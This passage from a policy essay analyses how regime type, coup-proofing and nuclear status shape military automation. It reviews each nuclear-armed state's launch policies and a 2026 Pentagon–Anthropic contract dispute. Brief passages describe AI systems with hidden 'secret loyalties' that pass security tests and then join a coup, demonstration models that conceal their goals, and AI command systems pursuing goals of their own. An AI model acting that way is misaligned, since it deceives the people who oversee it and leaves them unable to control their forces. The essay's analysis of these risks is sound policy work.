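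Such a review would need people who understand both subjects. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the developers of the most capable AI models mostly know little about how nuclear forces work, and many of the people who run those forces or set policy for them know little about AI. Governments would have to give some AI specialists access to highly classified systems, and repeat the review when those systems change. A review every ten years would be of little use if the analysts who brief the president switch to a new model every few months.

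## Regime type and the loyalty of armed forces

An officer who can dismiss a false alarm can also refuse a genuine order. A ruler who fears his own army therefore sees human command as both a safeguard and a danger, and his choice about automation depends on threats from inside the state as well as on foreign rivals.

### Soldiers as a check on rulers

Every government relies on soldiers, police and intelligence officers to stay in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways this dependence restrains rulers. Members of the security forces can refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. They can also overthrow a government that does too much harm to them or to the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it.

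Machines could weaken both restraints. A ruler who sent armed robots against a crowd would not have to worry that they might refuse to fire on relatives. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators now depend on other people. A leader whose forces consisted of AI systems loyal only to him could seize power without winning human supporters. He might not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

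Forethought's warning applies even if developers learn to make AI do exactly what its owner intends, because a machine that perfectly followed one person's wishes would be ideal for a coup.

Soldiers' independence can do harm too, because an army that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one or topple an elected government. An elected leader with a disloyal army might therefore want obedient machines to protect the constitution.

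Rulers have long tried to control this danger through coup-proofing, measures to keep their own armed forces from overthrowing them. They promote officers for loyalty instead of ability, or maintain several military organisations that can watch and fight one another. Some also place political officers in army units to represent the regime. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of authoritarian regimes, finds strong evidence that political officers help prevent coups, but they are not especially effective against a coup already in progress.

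Coup-proofing often reduces fighting power. A loyal general may be a poor commander, and rival forces may cooperate badly in a war. Robots might give a ruler loyal forces without these drawbacks.

### Two predictions about autocracies

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz predicts that distrust of soldiers could lead autocrats to embrace AI. He gives the example of a fighter squadron, for which a ruler now has to give pilots armed aircraft they could turn against him. With remotely piloted or AI-enabled aircraft, a small group of loyalists could run a larger force from command posts that the regime controls.

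Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear weapons. An autocrat may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose him will disobey a launch order, and automation would leave fewer people between him and the weapons. Horowitz therefore thinks autocrats may accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces than democratic leaders would.

In the AI Frontiers commentary, Peter W. Singer, an American writer on the future of war, argues instead that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to delegate important decisions to anyone or anything. His example is China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which reserves the launch order for the leader of the Communist Party.

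Both predictions can be right if autocrats use machines to carry out orders but keep giving the orders themselves. Singer's description of China fits this. He writes that Chinese leaders want to steer military operations from Beijing and want machines that follow their orders. Horowitz accepts that autocrats may seem sceptical of AI at first because they do not want to delegate power to machines.

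Suppose a launch order has to pass through five people in turn, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The order gets through 59 percent of the time. If machines replace four of the five, it gets through 90 percent of the time, and the ruler has not given up any decision. But he has removed four of the five people who might have stopped an order he gave in a panic or because of a false alarm.

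A state whose ruler alone makes every decision to launch could truthfully promise to keep a human in the loop. The promise would provide much less protection than it does in a state where several people can stop the order.

The predictions still conflict over what happens when the ruler is dead or out of contact. Singer thinks no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later. But the Soviet leadership, which rejected pre-delegation to its generals, built the Perimeter system in case it was killed or cut off. A ruler who wants retaliation to follow his death has to rely on other people or a machine, and he may prefer the machine if he distrusts his generals.

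### New people to distrust

Automation also creates new risks for an autocrat. Horowitz notes that it would work against the practice of having several armed organisations balance one another. If loyalists control a large robotic force from one command post, anyone who captures that post gains control of the force.

The ruler also has to trust the people who build and update the machines. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve the state but covertly serves someone else. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. A military robot with a secret loyalty might pass every security test and then join a coup once deployed.

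A conspiracy among soldiers is dangerous for the plotters partly because they have to recruit so many people. If they need ten commanders, and each person they approach has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting them, they have only an 11 percent chance of keeping the plot secret. If they need only one engineer with access to the control software, the chance rises to 80 percent. Automation may therefore protect rulers from mutiny but expose them to betrayal by a few specialists.

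A ruler could reduce the risk of a coup using automated forces by buying from several suppliers, dividing the force between separate networks and having different agencies inspect the code. These measures would have some of the same drawbacks as coup-proofing a human army, since separate networks may fight less well together.

### Evidence from armed drones

Armed drones are the closest tested comparison. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. They suggest that the two want armed drones for different reasons.

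In *Who's prone to drone?*, a later study covering 1994 to 2019, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that regime type had no significant effect on whether states sought or obtained armed drones until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. They attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to obtain, mainly for non-democracies.

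This gives Horowitz's prediction little support. Autocrats distrusted their soldiers before 2011 too, so distrust alone cannot explain the change. It may still have contributed, because some autocrats may have wanted drones earlier but not tried to get them while nobody would sell. The comparison is also imperfect because an ordinary armed drone still has a human pilot who can refuse to fire, although a ruler can supervise that pilot more closely.

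Research on AI in government also casts doubt on a simple division between regimes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices and finds similar features under different kinds of government, including overreliance on automation, gaps in oversight, and integrated administrative and military infrastructure. The systems did not have to be advanced or accurate to enable these practices. A democracy could therefore unintentionally weaken human checks by buying software and supervising it badly.

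### Pressures on democratic governments

Democratic leaders usually have less reason to fear their soldiers. Horowitz observes that the United States, Britain and Israel all have high-technology forces but regularly describe their trained, professional people as the key to their success. A leader who trusts the army has little to gain from removing its ability to refuse orders. Democratic leaders also face other, conflicting pressures.

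*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that a powerful state will find it politically easier to invade or intervene if autonomous weapons do much of the fighting, because fewer of its own people will die. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* finds that drones have already had this effect, because removing the risk to pilots makes some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants. Lin-Greenberg, who ran the war games on drone losses, told Space Daily that drones are "increasing the range of situations" in which leaders will use force.

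But a remotely controlled drone keeps soldiers as safe as an autonomous one does, provided that the pilot is far away and the radio link works. Aversion to casualties is therefore a strong reason to take people off the battlefield, but it favours removing them from decisions mainly when jamming would otherwise force a government to send soldiers.

Legal duties favour keeping a person responsible, but that person may not have to approve every attack. Singer notes that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The standards for other weapons are looser. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". An officer who switched on an autonomous weapon for an hour in a defined area might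 satisfy both.

Accountability to voters discourages leaders from automating a nuclear launch, but it can encourage them to automate conventional warfare. If a leader loses a war because the enemy's machines were faster, voters may ask why the country had kept its slower system.

### Opinion among publics and officers

In 2018, campaigners for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons commissioned a poll of adults in 26 countries. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports that 61 percent opposed using such weapons, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. Support was highest in India (50 percent) and Israel (41 percent), and opposition was highest in Turkey (78 percent).

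These answers did not differ consistently by type of government. Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* reports that 60 percent of respondents in China and 59 percent in Russia opposed the weapons, compared with 59 percent in France, 54 percent in Britain and 52 percent in the United States.

A similar poll in 2020 asked opponents for their main concerns and allowed more than one answer. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 66 percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent worried about technical failures. Only the last concern would clearly disappear if the weapons became reliable.

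Still, people may care more about performance than these answers suggest. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought autonomous weapons were compared with human-operated systems. Some opponents who cite a moral principle might therefore change their minds if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

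Fear of a rival can also change opinions. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that people who saw more competition from other countries were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. So were people with favourable views of AI in general, of militarism and of American dominance. These correlations do not show what caused the support, but they suggest that public opposition would be a weak barrier during an arms race.

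Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They varied the information people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Overall support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

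That result seems to conflict with the 2018 poll, in which more Chinese than American respondents were opposed. The surveys used different questions in different years, and wording affects the answers. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a weapon they think their government wants. Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, presents a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. He argues that the key question is how people's general expectations of technology turn into support for particular uses, not whether they are for or against AI.

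Officers' opinions may matter more than the public's, because officers advise governments and have to work with the machines. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) asked American officers about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a rival of similar strength. Overall, they doubted the merits of teaming soldiers with AI. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and whether regulators oversaw it.

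Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, a version of the same article, explains that each officer in the survey judged nine randomly varied scenarios, which produced more than 800 observations. But these came from nearly 100 people, whom Lushenko had not chosen to represent the US armed forces. The survey also can't test Horowitz's prediction, which concerns how autocrats regard their officers. An American president might treat officers' doubts about a machine as useful advice, while a dictator might treat them as another reason to replace the officers.

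### A single point of failure

Automation could concentrate control of an army even in a democracy whose leaders have no wish to stage a coup. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), an analysis for Forethought, describes how a general's order to take an island becomes hundreds of smaller orders, such as where to steer each ship and when to prepare the landing craft. Subordinates mostly obey, or the army would fall apart, but they can resist bad orders by questioning one that makes no sense on the ground, delaying a reckless one or refusing one that is "manifestly unlawful".

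Torges argues that machines could remove this resistance one layer at a time. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused. At the next stage, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divide the work among a swarm. Other machines could then direct several lead drones. In the extreme case, one person would command a fully automated force, and anyone who took over that position would control the entire force.

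The danger begins well before that extreme. Torges relates it to the number of people or machines that together control a decisive share of the force. A force is much easier to capture if an attacker has to compromise only five control systems instead of winning over a thousand officers, even if thousands of soldiers still serve elsewhere.

He identifies three threats. A foreign enemy could hack the system, a person with authority inside it could stage a coup, or the AI could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue goals of its own. Better AI might reduce the chance of a mistake and make hacking harder, but it would not stop a coup by someone with legitimate access, because the machines would be working as designed.

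Nuclear states have faced a similar problem, because a handful of people control enormous force. Torges divides their safeguards into three kinds. He calls the first "integrity of command", meaning the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes can prove who sent an order, and engineers can protect the systems that carry it.

"Containment" limits the damage if an attacker gets in. If an army divides its drones equally among ten networks, each with its own codes and control centre, an attacker who captures one centre gains a tenth of the force, and the other nine networks can fight back. But if all ten networks run the same software, an attacker could use one hidden flaw to capture them all. Containment therefore requires different software as well as separate codes, which makes the force more expensive and harder to coordinate.

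The remaining kind, "soundness of command", guards against bad orders from the rightful commander. A state could require two or more people to approve any large use of force. It could also design machines to refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as clear illegality. The grounds have to be narrow because a machine that refused any order it assessed as unwise would be taking command itself.

Commanders have good reason to welcome the first two kinds, because codes and separate networks stop other people from taking over their forces. Soundness of command restricts the commander's own power, and Torges notes that it usually needs the commander's agreement. A president who believes he will never give an unlawful order may still object to a machine that could wrongly refuse a lawful one. Requiring a second person's approval also takes time, and an enemy could block retaliation by killing that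 person.

More capable machines would only partly address this objection. A system that judged legality better than any officer would wrongly refuse fewer orders, but a commander who wanted no restraint would also object to its correct refusals.

Forethought's earlier work shows how such a safeguard could fail without anyone openly rejecting it. In one scenario, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Forethought recommends that governments settle such rules in advance, buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

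A legislature could write these limits into procurement law, and courts could enforce them. An autocrat would probably adopt codes and separate networks for his own safety, but few people in his state could make him accept a second key. Timing matters in a democracy too, because while an army is still mostly human, a leader who wants to remove the limits needs the cooperation of officers who can refuse. He will need fewer of them with each layer of command he automates.

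## How nuclear and non-nuclear powers differ

Both a ruler's trust in his soldiers and the enemies he faces influence how much he automates. A government that can retaliate after any attack can let humans decide slowly, while one that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to seek faster decisions.

States also differ in how much control their leaders keep over launching nuclear weapons. Under assertive command, the leadership keeps both the authority and the physical means to launch, for example by guarding the codes or storing warheads apart from missiles. Under delegative command, lower-ranking officers can launch in some circumstances without a new order. In the always/never dilemma, assertive command favours never allowing an unauthorised launch, while delegative command favours always being able to launch when needed.

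### The nine nuclear-armed states

No government publishes a frank estimate of whether its arsenal would survive an attack, so the table's ratings of second-strike capability and conventional strength are rough. The Arms Control Association lists statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

| State | Second strike | Conventional strength against main rivals | Launch authority | Statements and systems |
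|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very secure, mainly because of submarines | Stronger than Russia, closer to even with China in East Asia | President alone | Human in the loop for nuclear decisions; wide use of AI in conventional targeting |
| Russia | Secure, with a large and varied arsenal | Weaker than NATO | President, with the defence minister and chief of the General Staff; Perimeter as a backup | "Decisive" human role; uncrewed Poseidon torpedo |
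| China | Fairly secure and improving | Strong near its coast, weaker than the United States elsewhere | Chairman of the Central Military Commission | Human responsibility and control; AI in conventional forces |
| Britain | Secure, but dependent on submarines | Weaker than Russia without allies | Prime minister, with letters of last resort | Human political control "at all times" |
| France | Secure, mainly because of submarines | Weaker than Russia without allies | President | Same 2022 commitment as Britain and the United States |
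| India | Secure against Pakistan, less so against China | Stronger than Pakistan, weaker than China | Civilian leaders | Nuclear decisions under human control; AI targeting in 2025 |
| Pakistan | Less secure, mainly land-based | Weaker than India | A council of ministers and commanders, with strong army influence | Support for human control as a principle |
| Israel | Probably secure | Stronger than its neighbours | Secret, probably civilian | No nuclear pledge; AI targeting in Gaza |
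| North Korea | Insecure but improving | Weaker than South Korea and the United States | Kim Jong Un, with power to delegate since 2026 | Law on automatic retaliation |

### The United States

American policy on AI and nuclear launch began with a commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House, had suggested in mid-2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Pentagon officials found this "weird", and that the idea got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns.

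Congress adopted a narrower version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes its policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The section also covers the checks that prove an order is genuine. It does not require a person to prepare the information the president uses to decide.

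In May 2026 the Trump administration restored the promise about "informing" the president but left out the words "all actions critical to". Under the 2022 wording, every critical step needs a person. The 2026 wording might allow one person to supervise a mostly automated process at each stage, although the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. Either version would rule out the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin discussed.

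It is less clear whether the promise would hold once a nuclear war had started. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, because nobody has used them in war since 1945. After that, he expects leaders to delegate, and AI might even make some decisions about further nuclear use. The posture review's sentence makes no exception for decisions after the first use.

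In the same discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes a hypothetical case in which a president approves a general plan to destroy China's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack the individual targets. A human has decided to go to nuclear war, but no human approves the individual strikes. No American nuclear delivery system has this autonomy today, and Vaddi was thinking about 30 years ahead.

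American officials are much keener to use AI for advice. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Peters (2026) opposes letting machines make launch decisions in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, but wants software that predicts how an enemy would respond to each American option. In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The software predicts a 68 percent chance of large conventional strikes in return, a 20 percent chance of no response and a 12 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii.

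Peters argues that refusing to use AI would be irresponsible if it predicts such reactions better than people do. That is hard to dispute, but there is no record of nuclear wars to check the 12 percent estimate against. If the model had put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 2 percent instead, a president might have approved the attack. The president would still have made the decision, but the model's estimate would have largely determined it.

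### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

For conventional weapons, the US government has refused to let a supplier impose similar limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, sold it to the Pentagon under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to a timeline drawn from the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In late February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

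Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed less about autonomy itself than their quarrel suggested. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He offered to help make it more reliable. He also wanted proper oversight, because such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops. His objection is mainly that the technology is unreliable, so most of it would weaken if the technology improved.

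The Pentagon had publicly denied that it intended to remove humans from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the Pentagon and Anthropic might simply define "autonomous" differently. But if the Pentagon had no plans for autonomous weapons, it gave up a major supplier to keep the option of pursuing them later.

The Pentagon also feared depending on Anthropic. In a memorandum, it noted that the company could change Claude's safeguards and the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. It also cited an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and questioned whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The democratic government's worry was similar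 to that of an autocrat who replaces soldiers with machines and then has to worry about the loyalty of engineers.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The dissenting judge warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

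If the appeals court's ruling stands, suppliers will struggle to protect human control through their contracts, and Congress or the Pentagon will have to set the limits. The dispute also shows that a secure nuclear arsenal does little to restrain the automation of other weapons. In the same year, the United States repeated its promise about nuclear weapons and fought in court to keep its options open for all others.

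### Russia

In its report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders. This would be consistent with a good deal of automation at lower levels. It might even be consistent with Perimeter, if the general staff's decision to switch the system on counts as the decisive judgement.

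In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and accepted that a human is responsible for the decision to use force. But it opposed using "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, since diplomats could agree on such a phrase while each meaning something different by it, though the phrase "decisive role" is no easier to define.

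A promise that a person will make the launch decision may not ensure human control after launch. Russia's uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, is an example. A person can order its launch, so it does not contradict Russia's pledge. But at 100 km/h, it would take two and a half days to travel 6,000 kilometres. Governments could agree on a ceasefire in that time, but Russia might be unable to recall the torpedo because radio hardly penetrates seawater. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but it flies for only about half an hour. McGuire says Poseidon has raised American concerns about accidental use and escalation. The American pledge covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it, whereas Russia's statement does not mention ending it.

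O'Brien argues that Russia built weapons such as Poseidon to get past American missile defences. This is a more convincing explanation for the torpedo than a desire for faster decisions or distrust of soldiers. Poseidon takes days to arrive, so it would not help a government that wants to decide faster. Distrust of soldiers is an unlikely motive because somebody still has to launch the torpedo, and there are ordinary reasons to leave out a crew that would not return. If O'Brien is right, Russian leaders may feel less sure of their ability to retaliate than the size of their arsenal suggests.

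### China

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". American officials usually present human control as a protection against accidents, but as the phrase "unauthorized actions" implies, it also protects the Chinese leadership against subordinates who act without permission.

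This fits Singer's account of leaders who want to steer military operations from Beijing. Software could turn their general instructions into specific orders for thousands of ships, aircraft and drones, then report how each unit carried them out. Local officers would have less discretion as a result.

Central control from Beijing depends on communications that the United States would probably attack early in a war. A drone squadron that lost contact would have to stop, take orders from a local officer or continue on its own. A leadership that distrusted its officers might prefer to let the drones continue under strict instructions, so its wish for central control could lead to out-of-the-loop weapons in a war.

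The public evidence on what China has built is thin. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) cites an analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for China's use of AI to manage warships, to evaluate threats, and in uncrewed systems for surveillance and attack. It cites the same analysis for very similar Indian projects, so the details need checking. None of these projects gives a machine authority over nuclear launch.

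China's history fits poorly with the theory that insecure states automate nuclear retaliation. For decades, a surprise attack might have destroyed much of its small arsenal, but there is no public evidence that it built an automated retaliation system. Its leaders kept tight control and later expanded the arsenal. Like automation, having more missiles makes a second strike more secure, but it doesn't take any decision away from the chairman.

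### Britain and France

Britain and France have small arsenals and would be weaker than Russia in a conventional war without their allies. But each keeps missile submarines at sea, so it could still retaliate after an attack on its capital. In 2022 they joined the United States in promising human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. Britain also promised that political control over its nuclear weapons would remain human "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows Britain to use AI for everything except the decision.

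Britain's letters of last resort work only if a submarine's crew can fire without a new code from London, so they depend on delegative command. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Britain faces the same danger but relies on the judgement of a few naval officers. A government that feared a mutiny would find this reliance much harder to accept.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

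India is stronger than Pakistan in conventional forces but weaker than China. In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Nazir and Imtiaz report that an Indian officer acknowledged that India had used an AI system for conventional targeting against Pakistan in May 2025 and put the system's accuracy at 94 percent.

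Nazir and Imtiaz conclude that one strike in 17 might be wrong, although that figure may be the software's error rate in identifying objects, before any human check. Even so, a system that made 20 independent identifications at 94 percent accuracy would have a 71 percent chance of making at least one mistake. Some missiles in South Asia can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so Pakistan could mistake an erroneous strike for an attack on its nuclear forces. The two researchers, both educated or employed in Islamabad, are more critical of India than of Pakistan and rely largely on other people's reports.

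Pakistan has more to fear from a sudden defeat and fewer ways to hide its weapons. According to theories about insecure and conventionally weak states, it should be among the first to automate. Yet Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports human control over nuclear decisions and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. Its statement does not describe Pakistan's own procedures. The principle may also serve Pakistan's interests, because limits on both sides benefit the side with less advanced AI.

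Pakistan's nuclear forces create more pressure to delegate launch authority to officers than to machines. Pakistan has short-range missiles for use against an Indian armoured advance, and they would be useless if permission to fire arrived after Indian tanks had overrun the launchers. The army has great influence over nuclear policy and presumably trusts its own officers, so it has less reason than a fearful dictator to replace them with machines.

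Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise anything about how it would launch them. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, it used the AI systems Lavender and Gospel in Gaza to generate targets faster than analysts could independently verify them. Israel used AI because it wanted more targets than its analysts could find by hand, not because it feared conquest. It was much stronger than Hamas and had a nuclear arsenal in reserve.

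### North Korea's automatic strike and power to delegate

North Korea has come closest to announcing automated retaliation as a policy. A September 2022 law confirmed Kim Jong Un's sole authority over nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers his command system, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the clause is meant to deter a decapitation strike by showing that killing Kim would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

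"Automatically" probably means that people would follow an order prepared in advance, not that a computer would fire the missiles. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) points out that the law also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. The article predicts that Kim will prepare an order to fire at chosen targets, which officers would pass on without reconsidering it. This would resemble automated retaliation, since nobody would make a fresh decision.

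Kim had other ways to prepare for his death. He could have named a successor with authority over nuclear weapons, but an heir might become a rival, or might choose to survive instead of retaliating. He could have authorised generals in advance to fire if they lost contact with him, but he has replaced senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did, which suggests he does not trust them. He could also have given officers control of short-range weapons while keeping the long-range missiles himself. A prepared order avoids sharing power, but it gives enemies a strong reason to attack Kim before he can send it.

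The trigger for the strike is also looser than Perimeter's, because the law does not require a nuclear explosion. A conventional missile hitting a command bunker might be enough, and perhaps a cyberattack. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. Better sensors would reduce false alarms but would not settle what counts as putting the command system "in danger".

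In March 2026 North Korea revised its constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the old text with a version that South Korea's government released in May. The new Article 89 gives Kim Jong Un explicit command of nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. North Korea had never mentioned delegation in this context before.

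Some press reports confused this change with the earlier law. The Week's *'Terrified' Kim Jong-un ensures nuclear launch if he is killed by enemy* (2026) presented the automatic strike as new and linked it to the war in Iran, but the words it quoted closely match the 2022 law. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* separates the two provisions and explains that the new one could let the head of the command organisation decide on retaliation. The killing of Iran's supreme leader on 28 February may have hastened this change, but the automatic strike clause was already in the 2022 law.

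*North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea published the full text of its constitution in November, for the first time since revising it. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the text is consistent with the version Seoul had obtained.

Delegation makes decapitation harder. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of silencing Kim before he can order retaliation. If two other command posts can also give the order, and each has the same independent chance of being silenced, the chance that all three are silenced is about 22 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because one cyberattack or informer might expose all three. Each added post brings in people who could launch by mistake or turn against Kim, which may be why he allowed himself to delegate without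 promising to do so.

The size and purpose of the arsenal have also changed. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates that North Korea has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and produces enough material each year for another 7 to 18. At that pace, the arsenal would reach about 120 to 260 weapons by mid-2035. Han also describes exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea. In 2022, 38 North argued that a prepared order suits only one massive act of revenge, and that battlefield use would require Kim to delegate more. The new constitution is consistent with that forecast, though nobody outside the regime knows whether he has used the power to delegate.

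### States without nuclear weapons

A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally could lose its independence if its army is too slow. Let *d* be the amount by which automation lowers the chance of defeat, *C* the cost of defeat, and *A* the expected cost of the accidents and escalation that automation brings. The state gains from automating when

*d* × *C* > *A*.

Suppose that automation lowers the chance of defeat by two percentage points and that its accidents cause 10 units of damage. If defeat would end the country, a loss of 1,000 units, the expected benefit is 20 and the state should automate. If a nuclear power would lose only a foreign war, a loss of 100 units, the expected benefit is 2 and it should not automate. But if better machines cut the damage from accidents to 1 unit, automation becomes worthwhile for both. The protection of a nuclear arsenal may therefore delay automation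 in conventional war without preventing it.

Ukraine is the clearest case of a state without such protection. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, which Moscow still controlled, in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia later invaded despite those assurances. Ukraine's allies have supplied weapons, money and intelligence, but none has sent its army to fight.

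Ukraine has automated quickly, but mostly in tasks that leave a person to choose the target. As of July 2026, it had not taken humans out of the loop even in individual engagements, although it was fighting for its survival. The main obstacle seems to be technical, since Ukrainian companies are working on drones that could search for targets alone. Amodei refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, but called partly autonomous ones like Ukraine's "vital to the defense of democracy".

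Russia is a useful comparison because it is fighting the same war but has a large nuclear arsenal. It has also turned to drones with machine guidance, since jamming cuts its pilots' radio links too. If fear of conquest were the main reason to automate, Ukraine should be far ahead of Russia in handing decisions to machines. Their similarity suggests that battlefield conditions matter at least as much as nuclear status. The comparison is imperfect because each side copies what works for the other, and Ukraine might have automated more if it had Russia's industry and population.

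An ally's nuclear guarantee could in principle replace a national arsenal. Hays explains that American nuclear forces are meant to reassure Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, which reduces their incentive to build their own nuclear weapons. A country that trusted this promise could keep slower human command for the same reason Britain can. But the ally might not risk its own cities, and the decision would belong to a foreign president. The guarantee may also cover only an invasion or a nuclear attack, leaving the protected state to deal with border clashes itself.

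South Korea has an American security guarantee but has not treated it as enough. Its "Kill Chain" plan calls for precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leaders, and a related plan threatens massive conventional retaliation. Automation is especially attractive for hunting mobile launchers. Han argues that North Korea's long-range missiles are meant to delay an American decision to intervene by threatening the United States. If South Korea doubts that the United States would intervene, it has a greater need for fast weapons of its own.

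Those weapons in turn affect North Korea's nuclear command. The Institute for the Study of War sees Kim's power to delegate partly as a response to the Kill Chain and partly as a way to keep scattered launchers usable after they lose contact with the capital. A non-nuclear state can therefore increase nuclear danger by making its conventional forces faster and more accurate, even if every system on both sides works as intended.

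Allies can also encourage restraint. A state that depends on foreign ammunition and intelligence has to consider what its suppliers will accept, and NATO's members have agreed that humans should be clearly responsible for military AI. This influence is likely to be strongest in peacetime, because an ally that refuses to fight will find it hard to insist that soldiers at the front use a slower weapon.

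### How far to trust what governments say

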